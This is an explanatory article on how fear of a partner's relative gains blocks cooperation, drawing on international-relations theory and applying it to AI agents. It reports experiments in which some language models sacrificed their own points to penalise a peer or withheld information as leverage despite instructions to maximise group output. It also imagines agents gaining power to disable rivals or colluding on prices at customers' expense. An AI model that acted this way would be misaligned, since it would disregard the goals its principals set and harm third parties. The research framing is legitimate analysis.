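# Devices for sustaining cooperation among AI agents that fear each other's relative gains

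## What a relative-gains fear is and how it blocks cooperation

A relative-gains fear is one party's reluctance to make a deal that would benefit it, because the deal would benefit its partner more. Two rival states that could both grow richer from trade may not trade if one expects the other to gain more and use the gains to build a stronger army. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations debated how much this fear matters. Their vocabulary also applies to other parties with no court or police above them, which may include AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and deal with other systems as they do so). Researchers have proposed several devices that could let AI agents cooperate despite the fear, such as dividing the benefits evenly or letting each agent read the other's source code.

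An agent's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets compared with having no deal. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus its partner's. If a deal brings agent A 2 units and agent B 5, both make an absolute gain, but A's relative gain is −3. A gains-wary agent values a deal less when its partner gains more than it does. The usual setting for the problem is anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above the parties can enforce their agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher power.

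### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without the fear

The standard model of cooperation under anarchy is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

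Players can avoid mutual defection if the game repeats. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player in a repeated game can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. One simple, harsh strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever after. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one. Two players who both follow this strategy expect 2/(1 − δ) each. A player who defects now gets 3, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is 1/2 or more.

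The political scientist Joseph Grieco thought that states do a different sum. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) he argued that a state's basic aim in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", and he offered a formula for how such a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity, the weight it puts on the gap between them. A gap in the partner's favour lowers U, and a gap in the state's favour raises it. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

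Put this formula into the repeated dilemma. When both players cooperate they gain equally, the gap is zero, and each values the round at 2 as before. When one player defects alone, though, the defector gets 3 and is also 3 ahead, so it values the round at 3 + 3k. Cooperation now requires

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + 3k + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k).

The threshold is the familiar 1/2 for k = 0, 4/5 for k = 1 and 7/8 for k = 2. Equivalently, the players must expect the game to last 2 + 3k rounds on average, which is 2 rounds without the fear, 5 at k = 1 and 8 at k = 2. Cooperation itself opens no gap between the players in this game, but the fear makes cooperation harder to sustain because it makes betrayal more tempting.

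The threshold never reaches 1, so a long enough future can always sustain cooperation that benefits both sides equally. Unequal benefits can make this impossible. Suppose mutual cooperation brings A 2 and B 3 in each round, with B's reward for lone defection raised to 4 so that the game stays a dilemma. A now values a cooperative round at 2 − k, against 1 for mutual defection. Once k reaches 1, A values mutual cooperation no more than mutual defection, so no amount of patience gives it a reason to cooperate. If both players care only about the gap between their payoffs, the game becomes zero-sum and no deal can please both.

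Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's account. Grieco's stated rule was that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout objected that this ignores what happens without the arrangement, since a state that faces destruction by a common enemy will sign an alliance even if the alliance favours its ally. Measuring V and W from the no-deal outcome answers most of this objection. He also objected that Grieco's formula is less strict than the stated rule. In his example, V = 25, W = 60 and k = 0.7, so U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state signs although its partner gains more than twice as much. This seems less of a defect than Lieshout thought, because real parties do sign lopsided deals, and the formula can be used to work out when they should refuse. They should do so when k exceeds V/(W − V), which is about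 0.71 in his example.

### Rank for its own sake, and fear of what a lead can do

Two different motives can produce the same k. An agent may care about rank for its own sake, as a chess player in a tournament does, and so mind a partner's larger gain even if the partner could never do anything with it. Or an agent may care only about its own outcomes and worry that a partner who pulls ahead will use the lead to coerce it. The distinction matters for every device that follows, because a guarantee that the partner cannot exploit its lead would reassure only the second kind of agent.

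In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to states' preferences. His model is a two-stage game between two states that do not care about rank in itself. They first decide whether to cooperate for economic benefit. Then each decides whether to use force, and the gains from the first stage affect who would win.

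Suppose A and B each hold half of a resource worth 10, and a proposed deal would give A 2 units and B 5. Either side can later fight for the whole resource, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. Without the deal, each side would have an even chance of winning, and neither attacks. With the deal, B would be 3 units ahead and would win a fight with probability 0.8.

If the cost of fighting is low, with c = 1, B expects 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from an attack and 5 from leaving A alone, so it attacks. A then expects 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 instead of its original 5. It gains 2 from the deal but loses 4 in the attack, so it should refuse. If the cost is high, with c = 4, B expects only 4 from an attack and leaves A alone. A keeps its 5 and gains 2, so it should accept, although B's lead is the same in both cases. In Grieco's terms, A behaves as if k were 4/3 in the low-cost case (2 − 4/3 × 3 = −2) and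 zero in the high-cost case, even though its preferences have not changed. E-IR, a website on international relations, draws the same general lesson that the prospects for cooperation are bleak when conflict has a low cost, and that cooperation becomes feasible when the cost is high enough to deter fighting.

This is a good reason to treat k as something to explain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, uses Powell's later work to argue that the two camps mistook an effect of the security environment for a cause of behaviour. The essay adds that anarchy alone cannot be the explanation either, because anarchy is constant and cooperation varies. It also warns against relying on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and there may be no next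 round in which to punish defection.

In the case where fighting destroys little, B expects 7 from a fight and A expects 1, so together they lose 2 of their 10 units. Both would do better if A handed over 3 units of its share, leaving B with 8 and itself with 2. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argued that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can stop rational states from reaching one. The first is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself.

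Both causes affect the original deal as well as the fight. B could promise never to use its lead, and if A believed the promise, the deal would go through and both would gain. But once B is ahead, it does better by breaking its promise, and A can foresee this. Even without fighting, B could use the threat of a fight to extract at least 2 of A's 5 units, which is everything A gained. Private information can also block the deal. Suppose A does not know whether the deal would bring B 5 or only 2, and puts the chance of 5 at q. With c = 1, the deal is then worth 2 − 4q to A, so A refuses if q is above one half. A partner that would gain only 2 then loses the deal as well, unless it can prove that its gain would be that small.

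### More than two parties

So far this assumes only two parties. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but matter much less as the number of actors grows. As a simplified example, suppose A has k = 1 and compares itself with the average of its rivals. With B as the only rival, the deal that brings A 2 and B 5 is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and A refuses. If a bystander who gets nothing is added, the rivals' average gain falls to 2.5, the deal is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and A accepts. With two bystanders, A gains more than the average rival. The deal still makes A lose ground to B, but A now gains ground on everyone else, and if it refuses, it must worry that another actor will take its place in the deal.

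This argument depends heavily on the averaging. An agent with one dangerous rival and ten harmless ones has no reason to average over all eleven, and Snidal himself allowed that relative gains might shape cooperation when a few states are central.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated their disagreement directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the advantages of placing the assumptions in preferences or in constraints. Snidal gave a further proof that his central result, that relative-gains concerns weaken as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

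Nobody in the exchange denied that two closely matched rivals have a relative-gains problem when each can coerce the other with little loss to itself. The participants disagreed about how common that situation is and whether k has other sources. Both questions are still open for AI agents, which developers are still designing.

### Why an AI agent might be gains-wary

An AI agent can fear a partner's lead without having anything like pride. Most goals take resources, such as computing power, money, access and time. If two agents have different goals and draw on the same resources, the one that gains more from today's deal may later be able to outbid, block or disable the other. This is Powell's mechanism, and it requires only that the agent plans ahead.

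Training or deployment could also produce the other motive, a concern with rank itself. A system rewarded for beating an opponent has learned from a signal in which k is effectively very large. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *neuralFOMO* that developers already run language models on leaderboards, in agent arenas and in systems where agents bid for tasks, all of which compare outcomes by design. An operator can also instruct a model to adopt an attitude. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes an experiment that prompted models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them write strategies for prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

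### What experiments on language models have found

Language models often cooperate well in studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner and earned 300 units, while human players in an earlier experiment earned a mean of 212.2. Falcon and Gemma models came close to Qwen, but Phi earned only 177. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 classical strategies and found them nice, quick to respond to provocation, and generous.

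These results provide little evidence about relative gains, however. Mutual cooperation in a symmetric game leaves no gap between the players' payoffs, so a player with k = 2 and a long horizon behaves exactly like a player with k = 0. *CoopEval* (2026) also told its models to maximise their own total points, which left little room for any concern about rank to show in their choices. A proper test has to make the model choose between a higher payoff for itself and a better position relative to its partner.

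Ramamoorthy and colleagues ran such a test on eight models. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and a peer. It then learned whether it was ahead or behind and could change its choice, and could change it again after seeing an option that the experimenters had assigned to the peer. In one version, the first of two options gave the model 5 points and the peer 7, and the second gave the model 4 and the peer 2. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both chose the second. GPT-5-mini explained that the larger sum would leave it worse off comparatively. In Grieco's formula, these two options are worth 5 − 2k and 4 + 2k, so choosing the second implies a k above 1/4.

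Another version of the game works almost as a measuring instrument for k, though its designers did not use it that way:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Value to the model | Best choice when k is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 5 − 2k | below 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 + 3k | between 1/5 and 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2 + 4k | between 2 and 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | −1 + 5k | above 3 |

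Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B and defended it as ethical because it was good for both sides. That defence fails because option A gives the pair 12 points in total and option B gives them 5. Llama 4 Maverick switched to giving up its own points to penalize the peer heavily, which would require a k above 2. Mistral Small cooperated throughout, and Grok-3-mini mostly tried to increase its own points.

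These numbers warrant caution. The prompt came close to announcing a contest by describing a 100-point evaluation and telling the models who was leading, and Claude's own explanation mentioned a "competitive evaluation". No peer was playing. The paper's summary scores are also hard to use, because the score for putting one's own points first is calculated in a way that makes it rise as a model gives points away. The individual choices are better evidence, and they suggest that several models will give something up for relative position when the prompt draws attention to it.

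*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closest to answering whether agents would do this without being invited to compete. The experiment put ten copies of one model in a shared environment for 20 rounds. Each copy earned $10,000 for every task it finished, and each task needed four pieces of information that other copies might hold. The sender kept any piece it sent, so sharing did not reduce its own earnings, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. In the formula, helping leaves V unchanged and raises W. An agent with k = 0 is indifferent and can follow the instruction, but an agent with any k above zero has a reason to withhold information.

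Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the best possible output. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 and GPT-5-mini both rose to about 95%, so they could do the work. When the software made the requests and the models had only to answer them, both stayed under 20%. (The smaller o3-mini showed the same pattern, but it had answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, so unwillingness can hardly be the whole story there.)

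An agent that fears its partner's relative gains would withhold information, but so might an agent saving it for a trade, which wants more for itself and may not mind how its partner does. Some 39% of o3's private reasoning explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, and one passage called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Two of the remedies that Yadav and colleagues tried help separate these explanations. Hiding the other agents' revenues raised output by 49% for GPT-5-mini, 29% for o3-mini and 22% for o3, which fits a concern with rank, although the same treatment also removed public messages and the agents' record of their own thoughts. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because that model had used the information to coordinate. Paying senders $1,000 for each piece of information nearly tripled o3's output. If each piece is worth a quarter of a task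 to the recipient, the payment outweighs the fear only when k is below 2/3. A modest payment could therefore often overcome o3's reason for withholding, whichever it was.

Other researchers have found models that put a positive weight on a partner's payoff, the reverse of a relative-gains fear. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for a shared resource and set production levels in a market. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents played selfishly. When given several rounds and a hint that everyone would do better by bidding low, they reasoned about fairness and moved towards the outcome with the highest total payoff. Yao and colleagues fitted a weight θ on the other agents' payoffs, which drifted towards 1 between similar agents, dropped to near zero as soon as a partner deviated, and declined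 as the last round approached. The hint makes the cooperation less surprising. Their equation for θ also does not allow negative values, so it could not have detected an agent that put a negative weight on its partner's payoff.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) varied the incentive for rank more directly by placing debating agents under zero-sum pressure. It found that extreme pressure set off what the paper calls over-competition, which made the debates less accurate and less reliable. Objective feedback on the task from an outside judge significantly reduced over-competition.

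The experiments do not support a single value of k for all language models, because the weight on a partner's payoff changes sign between models and between prompts. It may not even be stable for one model in one game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation shifts when experimenters multiply every payoff by the same positive number, which changes neither the incentives nor the threshold worked out above. The clearest findings on rank come from models released in 2025 or earlier, in games where no agent could use a lead to coerce another. Those findings bear on the taste for rank, but Powell's kind of fear, that a partner will use its lead to coerce, remains almost untested in AI agents.

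### Where a device can act

In the worked example, a device could get A to accept the deal in four ways. It could close the gap between their gains, since B would have no lead to use if the deal brought each of them 3.5. It could give A accurate information about the gap, since A will turn down a safe deal if it wrongly suspects that B will gain a large lead. It could keep B from exploiting a lead, either by making coercion leave B worse off or by binding B to a promise it would later like to break. Or it could merge A and B into one agent, so that A has no partner who could pull ahead.

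Taking away B's ability to exploit its lead helps if A fears being exploited, but not if A simply dislikes being behind. Closing the gap helps in both cases, provided the two sides can agree on how to measure it.

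## Dividing gains so that neither side pulls ahead

The most direct way to close a gap is to divide the benefits differently. Gains are balanced when the division leaves the parties' relative standing roughly unchanged. Agents that worry about relative gains do not need perfect balance, and Grieco's formula gives the amount of imbalance they will tolerate.

### Which splits both sides accept

Let A and B have the same sensitivity k, and let each accept any deal that it values at zero or more. A gains V and B gains W. A's condition is V − k(W − V) ≥ 0, which rearranges to V/W ≥ k/(1 + k). B's condition is the same with V and W swapped, so it puts an upper limit on the same ratio. Both accept when

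k/(1 + k) ≤ V/W ≤ (1 + k)/k.

The deal that brings A 2 units and B 5 produces 7 units in all. If the parties could divide those 7 units as they liked, these are the splits that both would accept:

| Sensitivity k | Ratio of A's gain to B's | A's part of the 7 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 to 7 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 to 5 | 1.17 to 5.83 |
| 1 | 1/2 to 2 | 2.33 to 4.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 3.11 to 3.89 |

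At k = 1, A refuses 2 of the 7 units but accepts 3. At k = 4, it refuses 3 as well. Both sides accept an equal split at any finite k, because it leaves no gap and each values its 3.5 units at 3.5. The range of acceptable splits narrows as k grows but never closes while k is finite. If the agents care only about rank, even the equal split is worth no more to them than no deal, so no split gives both a reason to agree.

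The two sensitivities can also differ. A's k sets the lower limit and B's sets the upper one. With k = 4 for A and k = 1 for B, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 2. The range favors the more fearful agent, so both agents have a reason to exaggerate their fear.

This arithmetic is a problem for the view that relative-gains fears often stop deals. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that these fears block a deal only if the parties face a commitment problem and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. He complained that scholars who stressed relative gains had never explained when such a division is impossible. Grieco had answered a similar complaint by observing that states sometimes receive unequal gains, which is true but does little to explain when they cannot avoid it.

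One plausible explanation is that some benefits are hard to divide. If two agents need a common protocol and each has built its own, whichever protocol they adopt will favour the agent that built it. They could still narrow the gap by reducing the larger gain. If they cut B's gain from 5 to 3, A at k = 1 values the deal at 2 − 1 = 1 and accepts, but the pair gets 5 units instead of 7. A transfer from B to A could avoid this waste. Fearon allowed for uncertainty as another explanation. Parties that dislike risk and cannot predict who will gain more might prefer no deal to every division on offer.

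### Equal shares or equal proportions

So far A and B have started level. If they start unequal, "balanced" has more than one meaning. Take two agents that hold 8 and 2 units of power and must share 6 more:

| Division | Shares | New holdings | Stronger agent's part of all power | Stronger agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | none | 8 and 2 | 80% | 6 |
| Equal shares | 3 and 3 | 11 and 5 | about 69% | 6 |
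| Same ratio as before | 4.8 and 1.2 | 12.8 and 3.2 | 80% | 9.6 |

If one agent holds 8 units and another holds 2, splitting a gain of 6 units equally keeps the stronger agent's lead at 6 but reduces its share of the total. Splitting the gain 4.8 to 1.2 preserves each agent's share but widens the lead to 9.6. Grieco's formula compares the agents' gains and ignores what they already hold, so it treats the equal split as neutral. A weaker agent that follows the formula will refuse the 4.8 to 1.2 split if k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above 1/3.

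The two agents can disagree in good faith. If an agent's chance of winning a conflict equals its fraction of the total power, equal shares lower the stronger agent's chance from 80% to about 69%, so it has good reason to object. If the outcome depends on the size of the lead, equal shares change nothing, and the weaker agent has good reason to object to the other rule. Power can also depend on thresholds. Suppose 4 units are enough for an agent to deter any attack. Equal shares bring the weaker agent to 5 units, so the stronger agent can no longer coerce it, even though the lead is unchanged.

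Each agent can therefore defend the rule that suits it. If the stronger agent insists on 4.8 units and the weaker on 3, they demand 7.8 units when only 6 are available, and they may end up with none. Measuring each side's power more accurately would not settle the dispute, because the agents could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which column should determine the split. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, remarked that scholars had paid too little attention to what decision makers perceive as balanced or equitable.

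### Agents with different rules of fairness

An AI agent may enter a negotiation with a fixed rule about which agreements are acceptable. A system usually learns to reach agreement with counterparts like those it met in training, since failures to agree lower its reward. If another developer trained its counterpart separately, the two may apply different rules. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes of AI, argues that greater intelligence would not remove this problem.

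The essay's example is a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, with war if the responder refuses. A responder might refuse even if war leaves it worse off than the offer, because an agent that accepts anything will get poor offers, and a commitment to refuse unfair ones protects it. A system could acquire such a commitment through training against other agents or by imitating people, or its developers could install it on purpose. In the example above, a weaker agent committed to refusing anything below 3 units might meet a stronger one whose rule never lets it offer more than 1.2.

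The essay's evidence comes from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers from university students in Western countries were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Upbringing seems to give people different ideas of an acceptable split, and training might do the same for AI systems. There is less evidence that these differences cause bargains to fail. Some studies find less cooperation between members of different cultures than within one culture, but the essay treats this as weak evidence because ordinary distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

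If the agents negotiated over which rule to use, they would face the original problem again, because every rule favours one of them. A rule for choosing rules would only move the problem back a step. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that developers settle the question early, while they know little about which system any rule would favour. Two developers who each think their system equally likely to hold the 8 units or the 2 would expect an average of 3 units from either rule, so they could pick one without a dispute.

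Such ignorance may not last, because a developer that is well ahead knows which bargaining position its system will hold. In the essay's simple model, the two sides can still agree, because the leader can fix its rule first and the follower then does best by adapting. A close race is more dangerous, because both may lock in their rules before seeing what the other has chosen.

### How states have shared gains

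Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) is the best-known attempt to find relative-gains fears in a real negotiation. The Tokyo Round, a series of world trade talks from 1973 to 1979, produced codes to limit non-tariff barriers to imports, such as licensing rules and technical standards. Grieco examined how governments complied with the codes, settled disputes about them and developed the rules further between 1980 and 1987. He compared two explanations of their conduct. Liberal institutionalism holds that institutions can help states cooperate under anarchy, while realism, which Grieco favoured, holds that states also guard their relative position. He argued that international institutions may come under strain, and even collapse, because gains and costs are not shared in a balanced way.

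Fearon accepted that the United States and the European Community had bargained hard for relative advantage. But he found little evidence that either feared what the other would do with a lead, and Grieco himself seems to have accepted that military considerations were not at issue. This seriously weakens the negotiations as evidence of relative-gains fear, because an agent with k = 0 also bargains for a larger share. A government may worry about losing a high-technology industry in which early success brings lasting advantages simply because it wants its own country to be richer. To show relative-gains fear, a study would have to find a government that let a profitable deal fail, or accepted a loss to reduce its partner's gain, because it expected the partner to use the gain against it.

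Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, likewise criticized earlier studies in general for not separating policies meant to increase security from policies meant to increase prosperity. He examined two cases in which security fears should have been strong, Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Relative economic gains did not seem very important in either. Liberman attributed this partly to the presence of several great powers, which fits Snidal's argument about the number of states, so his cases are weaker evidence about two isolated rivals.

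Territory offers a clearer example of balanced gains. European powers in the eighteenth century often followed a principle of compensation, by which a state that saw its rival acquire land expected something equivalent for itself. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed at how much it might gain. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take land from Poland. By common estimates, the partition of 1772 gave them the following:

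| Power | Area (square kilometres) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 1.3 million |
| Austria | 83,000 | 2.65 million |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 0.6 million |

Russia gained the most land and Austria the most people. Prussia gained the least of both, but its share connected East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom and gave it control of trade on the lower Vistula, Poland's main route to the sea. The three powers could agree partly because each could point to a measure by which it had done well.

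All of the divided land came from Poland. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 they and Austria divided what was left. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918. A division can be balanced between the parties and still ruin someone outside the deal, and a rule of compensation encourages the parties to look for a victim large enough to satisfy everyone. Two AI agents that sell the same product could stay even with each other at their customers' expense by raising their prices together and splitting the extra profit evenly.

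### Holding out for the better split

If many splits are acceptable, the parties still have to choose one. Grieco's formula implies that this is no easier for agents that worry about relative gains, even though they have a narrower range to argue about. When A and B have the same k, their valuations of any split add up to V + W, since whatever one adds for the gap the other subtracts. At k = 0, A's best acceptable split gives it 7 units more than its worst. At k = 4 the difference is only 0.78 of a unit, but A still values the best split at 7 and the worst at 0, so the agents have as much reason to fight over that fraction of a unit as agents with k = 0 have to fight over all 7.

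Fearon modeled such a fight followed by a long period of cooperation. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and both are worse off while they have no deal. The chosen deal then divides one unit of benefit between them each year. Either state can gain by cheating until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

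A state that receives z a year will keep to the deal if

rD ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, D is the time its partner needs to detect cheating, a is the yearly payoff from undetected cheating, and c is the yearly loss from having no cooperation. The condition is easier to meet when the state is patient, meaning r is small. An even split also makes it easier to meet if both states would lose the same amount without cooperation, because in an uneven split the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. With a = 2, c = 1 and r at 10% a year, cooperation can be sustained with a detection time of up to 6.9 years under an even split, but only 4.6 years under a 90 to 10 split. Balanced gains therefore help sustain cooperation even between agents that do not fear each other's lead.

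Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. A patient state puts more weight on the years it will spend under the better deal, and it minds waiting less, so it holds out longer. Let x and y be what one state would get from its preferred deal and from the other deal. If the states do not agree at once, the average delay is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs without a deal. In Fearon's example the winner takes the whole unit (x = 1, y = 0) and having no deal costs each state 5 a year. The formula then reduces to 1/(10r). The average delay is one year if the states discount the future at 10% a year, and five years if they discount it at 2%.

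These delays are the worst the model allows, since it also has outcomes in which one side gives in sooner. The assumption that only two deals are possible matters even more. If the parties can propose any split and each knows how much waiting hurts the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient they are. When they don't know this, delay can return, because a side can hold out to show that waiting hurts it little.

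World trade talks fit this picture fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American government's negotiating authority was about to expire in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass as each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thought they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. He had no direct measure of patience, so he made a rough comparison between short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets, which governments often settle quickly, and border disputes, which can last for decades.

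An AI agent may be very patient if it expects to run for a long time or to have successors with the same goals. Fearon's model implies that its agreements would be easy to enforce and hard to reach. Any device that makes agreements last longer would strengthen both effects. A deadline after which the benefits disappear would shorten the bargaining standoff. Having other potential partners would also shorten it, because an agent that holds out risks being left out of the deal.

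### Trading power itself

The parties can also bargain directly over the power that a deal would shift. A rising state could reassure its declining rival by giving up some of its future power, as states have sometimes done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. In Chadefaux's model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), where neither side has private information, shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can negotiate over the things that determine their power.

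*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) provides some experimental support for the idea that reducing a shift in power helps prevent war. Players bargained in two stages. In each stage, the rising side made an offer and the declining side chose whether to accept it or fight. Between the stages, the rising side became more likely to win a fight. The declining side started fewer preventive wars when this change was smaller. The result does not show whether the players would have agreed to reduce the change themselves, as Chadefaux's proposal requires.

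Compute, the processing capacity on which AI agents run, is an obvious thing for them to trade. Suppose A and B each control 100 identical processors and consider sharing their software. Sharing would make A's processors 20% more productive and B's 50% more productive, so A would have the equivalent of 120 of the old processors and B 150. If B also gives A 11 processors, A has 111 and B has 89, and each ends up with the equivalent of about 133. B could instead close the gap by switching off 20 of its processors, much as a state might abandon an arms programme, but each would then have the equivalent of only 120.

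Whichever agent goes first risks ending up behind. If B hands over all 11 processors first, A can keep them, refuse to share its software, and lead 111 to 89. If A shares first, B can keep its processors and its lead. They could reduce the risk by exchanging one processor at a time for one part of the software, so that neither ever has much to gain by stopping.

A larger difficulty is that B could later use its profits to buy 11 new processors. A demilitarised zone has the same weakness, as Germany showed in 1936 by sending troops back into the Rhineland. Trading power removes today's lead, but B must still promise not to rebuild it, and A must be able to see whether B keeps the promise. The trade is safest when small differences in compute hardly affect who would win a conflict. If a few extra processors could decide the outcome, a small miscount or a software improvement that A does not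 know about would be enough to bring the fear back.

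## Side payments and enforceable contracts

A side payment is a transfer from one party to another that makes a deal acceptable. When a benefit is hard to divide, the agent that gains more from it can give the other agent something else instead of a share. The required size of the payment depends on what the recipient can do with it.

Suppose a deal gives A 10 and B 4, and both agents have a sensitivity of k = 1. B values the deal at 4 − (10 − 4) = −2 and refuses. Now let A pay B an amount t in something that counts as power, such as processors, so that A ends up with 10 − t and B with 4 + t. B then values the deal at −2 + 3t and A values it at 16 − 3t, so both accept any payment between 2/3 and 16/3. (These are the limits of the acceptable splits again, with B's part of the 14 units running from 4.67 to 9.33.)

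A could also compensate B with something that B values but cannot turn into power, such as using idle time to finish a task that B wants done for its own sake. The gap stays at 6 however much of this work A does, so B accepts only if the work is worth at least 2 to it. That is three times the smallest payment in processors that B would accept.

### The currency of payment

A unit of payment adds 1 to B's valuation if B values the thing itself. It adds k if it makes B more powerful, and another k if it makes A less powerful. B's smallest acceptable payment therefore varies with the currency:

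| Payment | Effect of one unit on B's valuation | Smallest payment at k = 1 | Smallest payment at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives B some of its processors | 1 + 2k | 0.67 | 2.36 |
| A lets B copy a useful program and keeps its own copy | 1 + k | 1 | 4.33 |
| A does B a favour that changes neither side's power | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| A destroys some of its own processors | k | 2 | 5.2 |

As B's k grows, the payment in processors approaches 3, half the gap, while the payment in favours grows without limit and may exceed what A can or will pay. If A has k = 0, it will give up at most the 10 it gains, so a payment in favours cannot save the deal once B's k exceeds 7/3, though a payment in processors can at any finite k.

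If B fears coercion but does not mind being behind in itself, a favour from A has to make up for what B expects to lose when A uses its lead, and A must be unable to take it back. A finished task may qualify, but a bank balance that A could later seize does not.

Of the things AI agents might trade, compute is the clearest case of a payment in power. Money is harder to classify because it counts as power only to the extent that the recipient can buy power with it, and that can change after the deal. Credits that B can spend only on a stated purpose are closer to a favour, unless they free up B's other money to buy power. If A pays by letting B use a system that A runs, B benefits, but A may gain leverage because it can threaten to cut B off. Giving B a permanent copy of the system would avoid this. An agent with an open-ended goal may also value few things that don't add to its power, since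 more compute helps with almost any goal.

### Power and the terms of a deal

Governments sometimes pay each other to settle disputes. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay use this case to introduce their argument that if states can make side payments, the policy they agree on does not depend on which of them is more powerful.

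In their model, one side proposes a policy together with a payment, and the other accepts or walks away. As an illustration, let A own a computing cluster and offer B the use of it for x hours a day. The time is worth 8x − x² to B and costs A x², so the two gain most in total at 2 hours. A would lose 10 if they reached no agreement, while B's alternative to the deal may be good or bad:

| Value of B's alternative | Hours without side payments | Hours with side payments | Payment |
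|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | B pays A 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | A pays B 3 |

Without payments, A offers just enough hours to match B's alternative, so a stronger B gets more hours. With payments, they settle on 2 hours regardless of B's strength, which affects only the size of the payment. Kennard and colleagues conclude that realists such as Grieco were wrong to expect relative power to shape the design of international institutions.

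This result concerns policies, but an agent that fears relative gains worries about payoffs. B ends up with 7 or 15 whether or not payments are possible. More generally, each side in the model gets the value of its alternative plus a share of the surplus that depends on its power to make proposals. Payments stop this power from distorting the policy, but it still determines who gains more.

The agents in the model don't care about relative gains, but the main conclusion would still hold if they did, as long as the payments count as power. Two agents with any finite k would still choose the 2 hours, because they could divide the larger total in a way that both prefer. If they can pay only in favours and one is more fearful than the other, they may choose a less productive policy that shrinks the gap between them.

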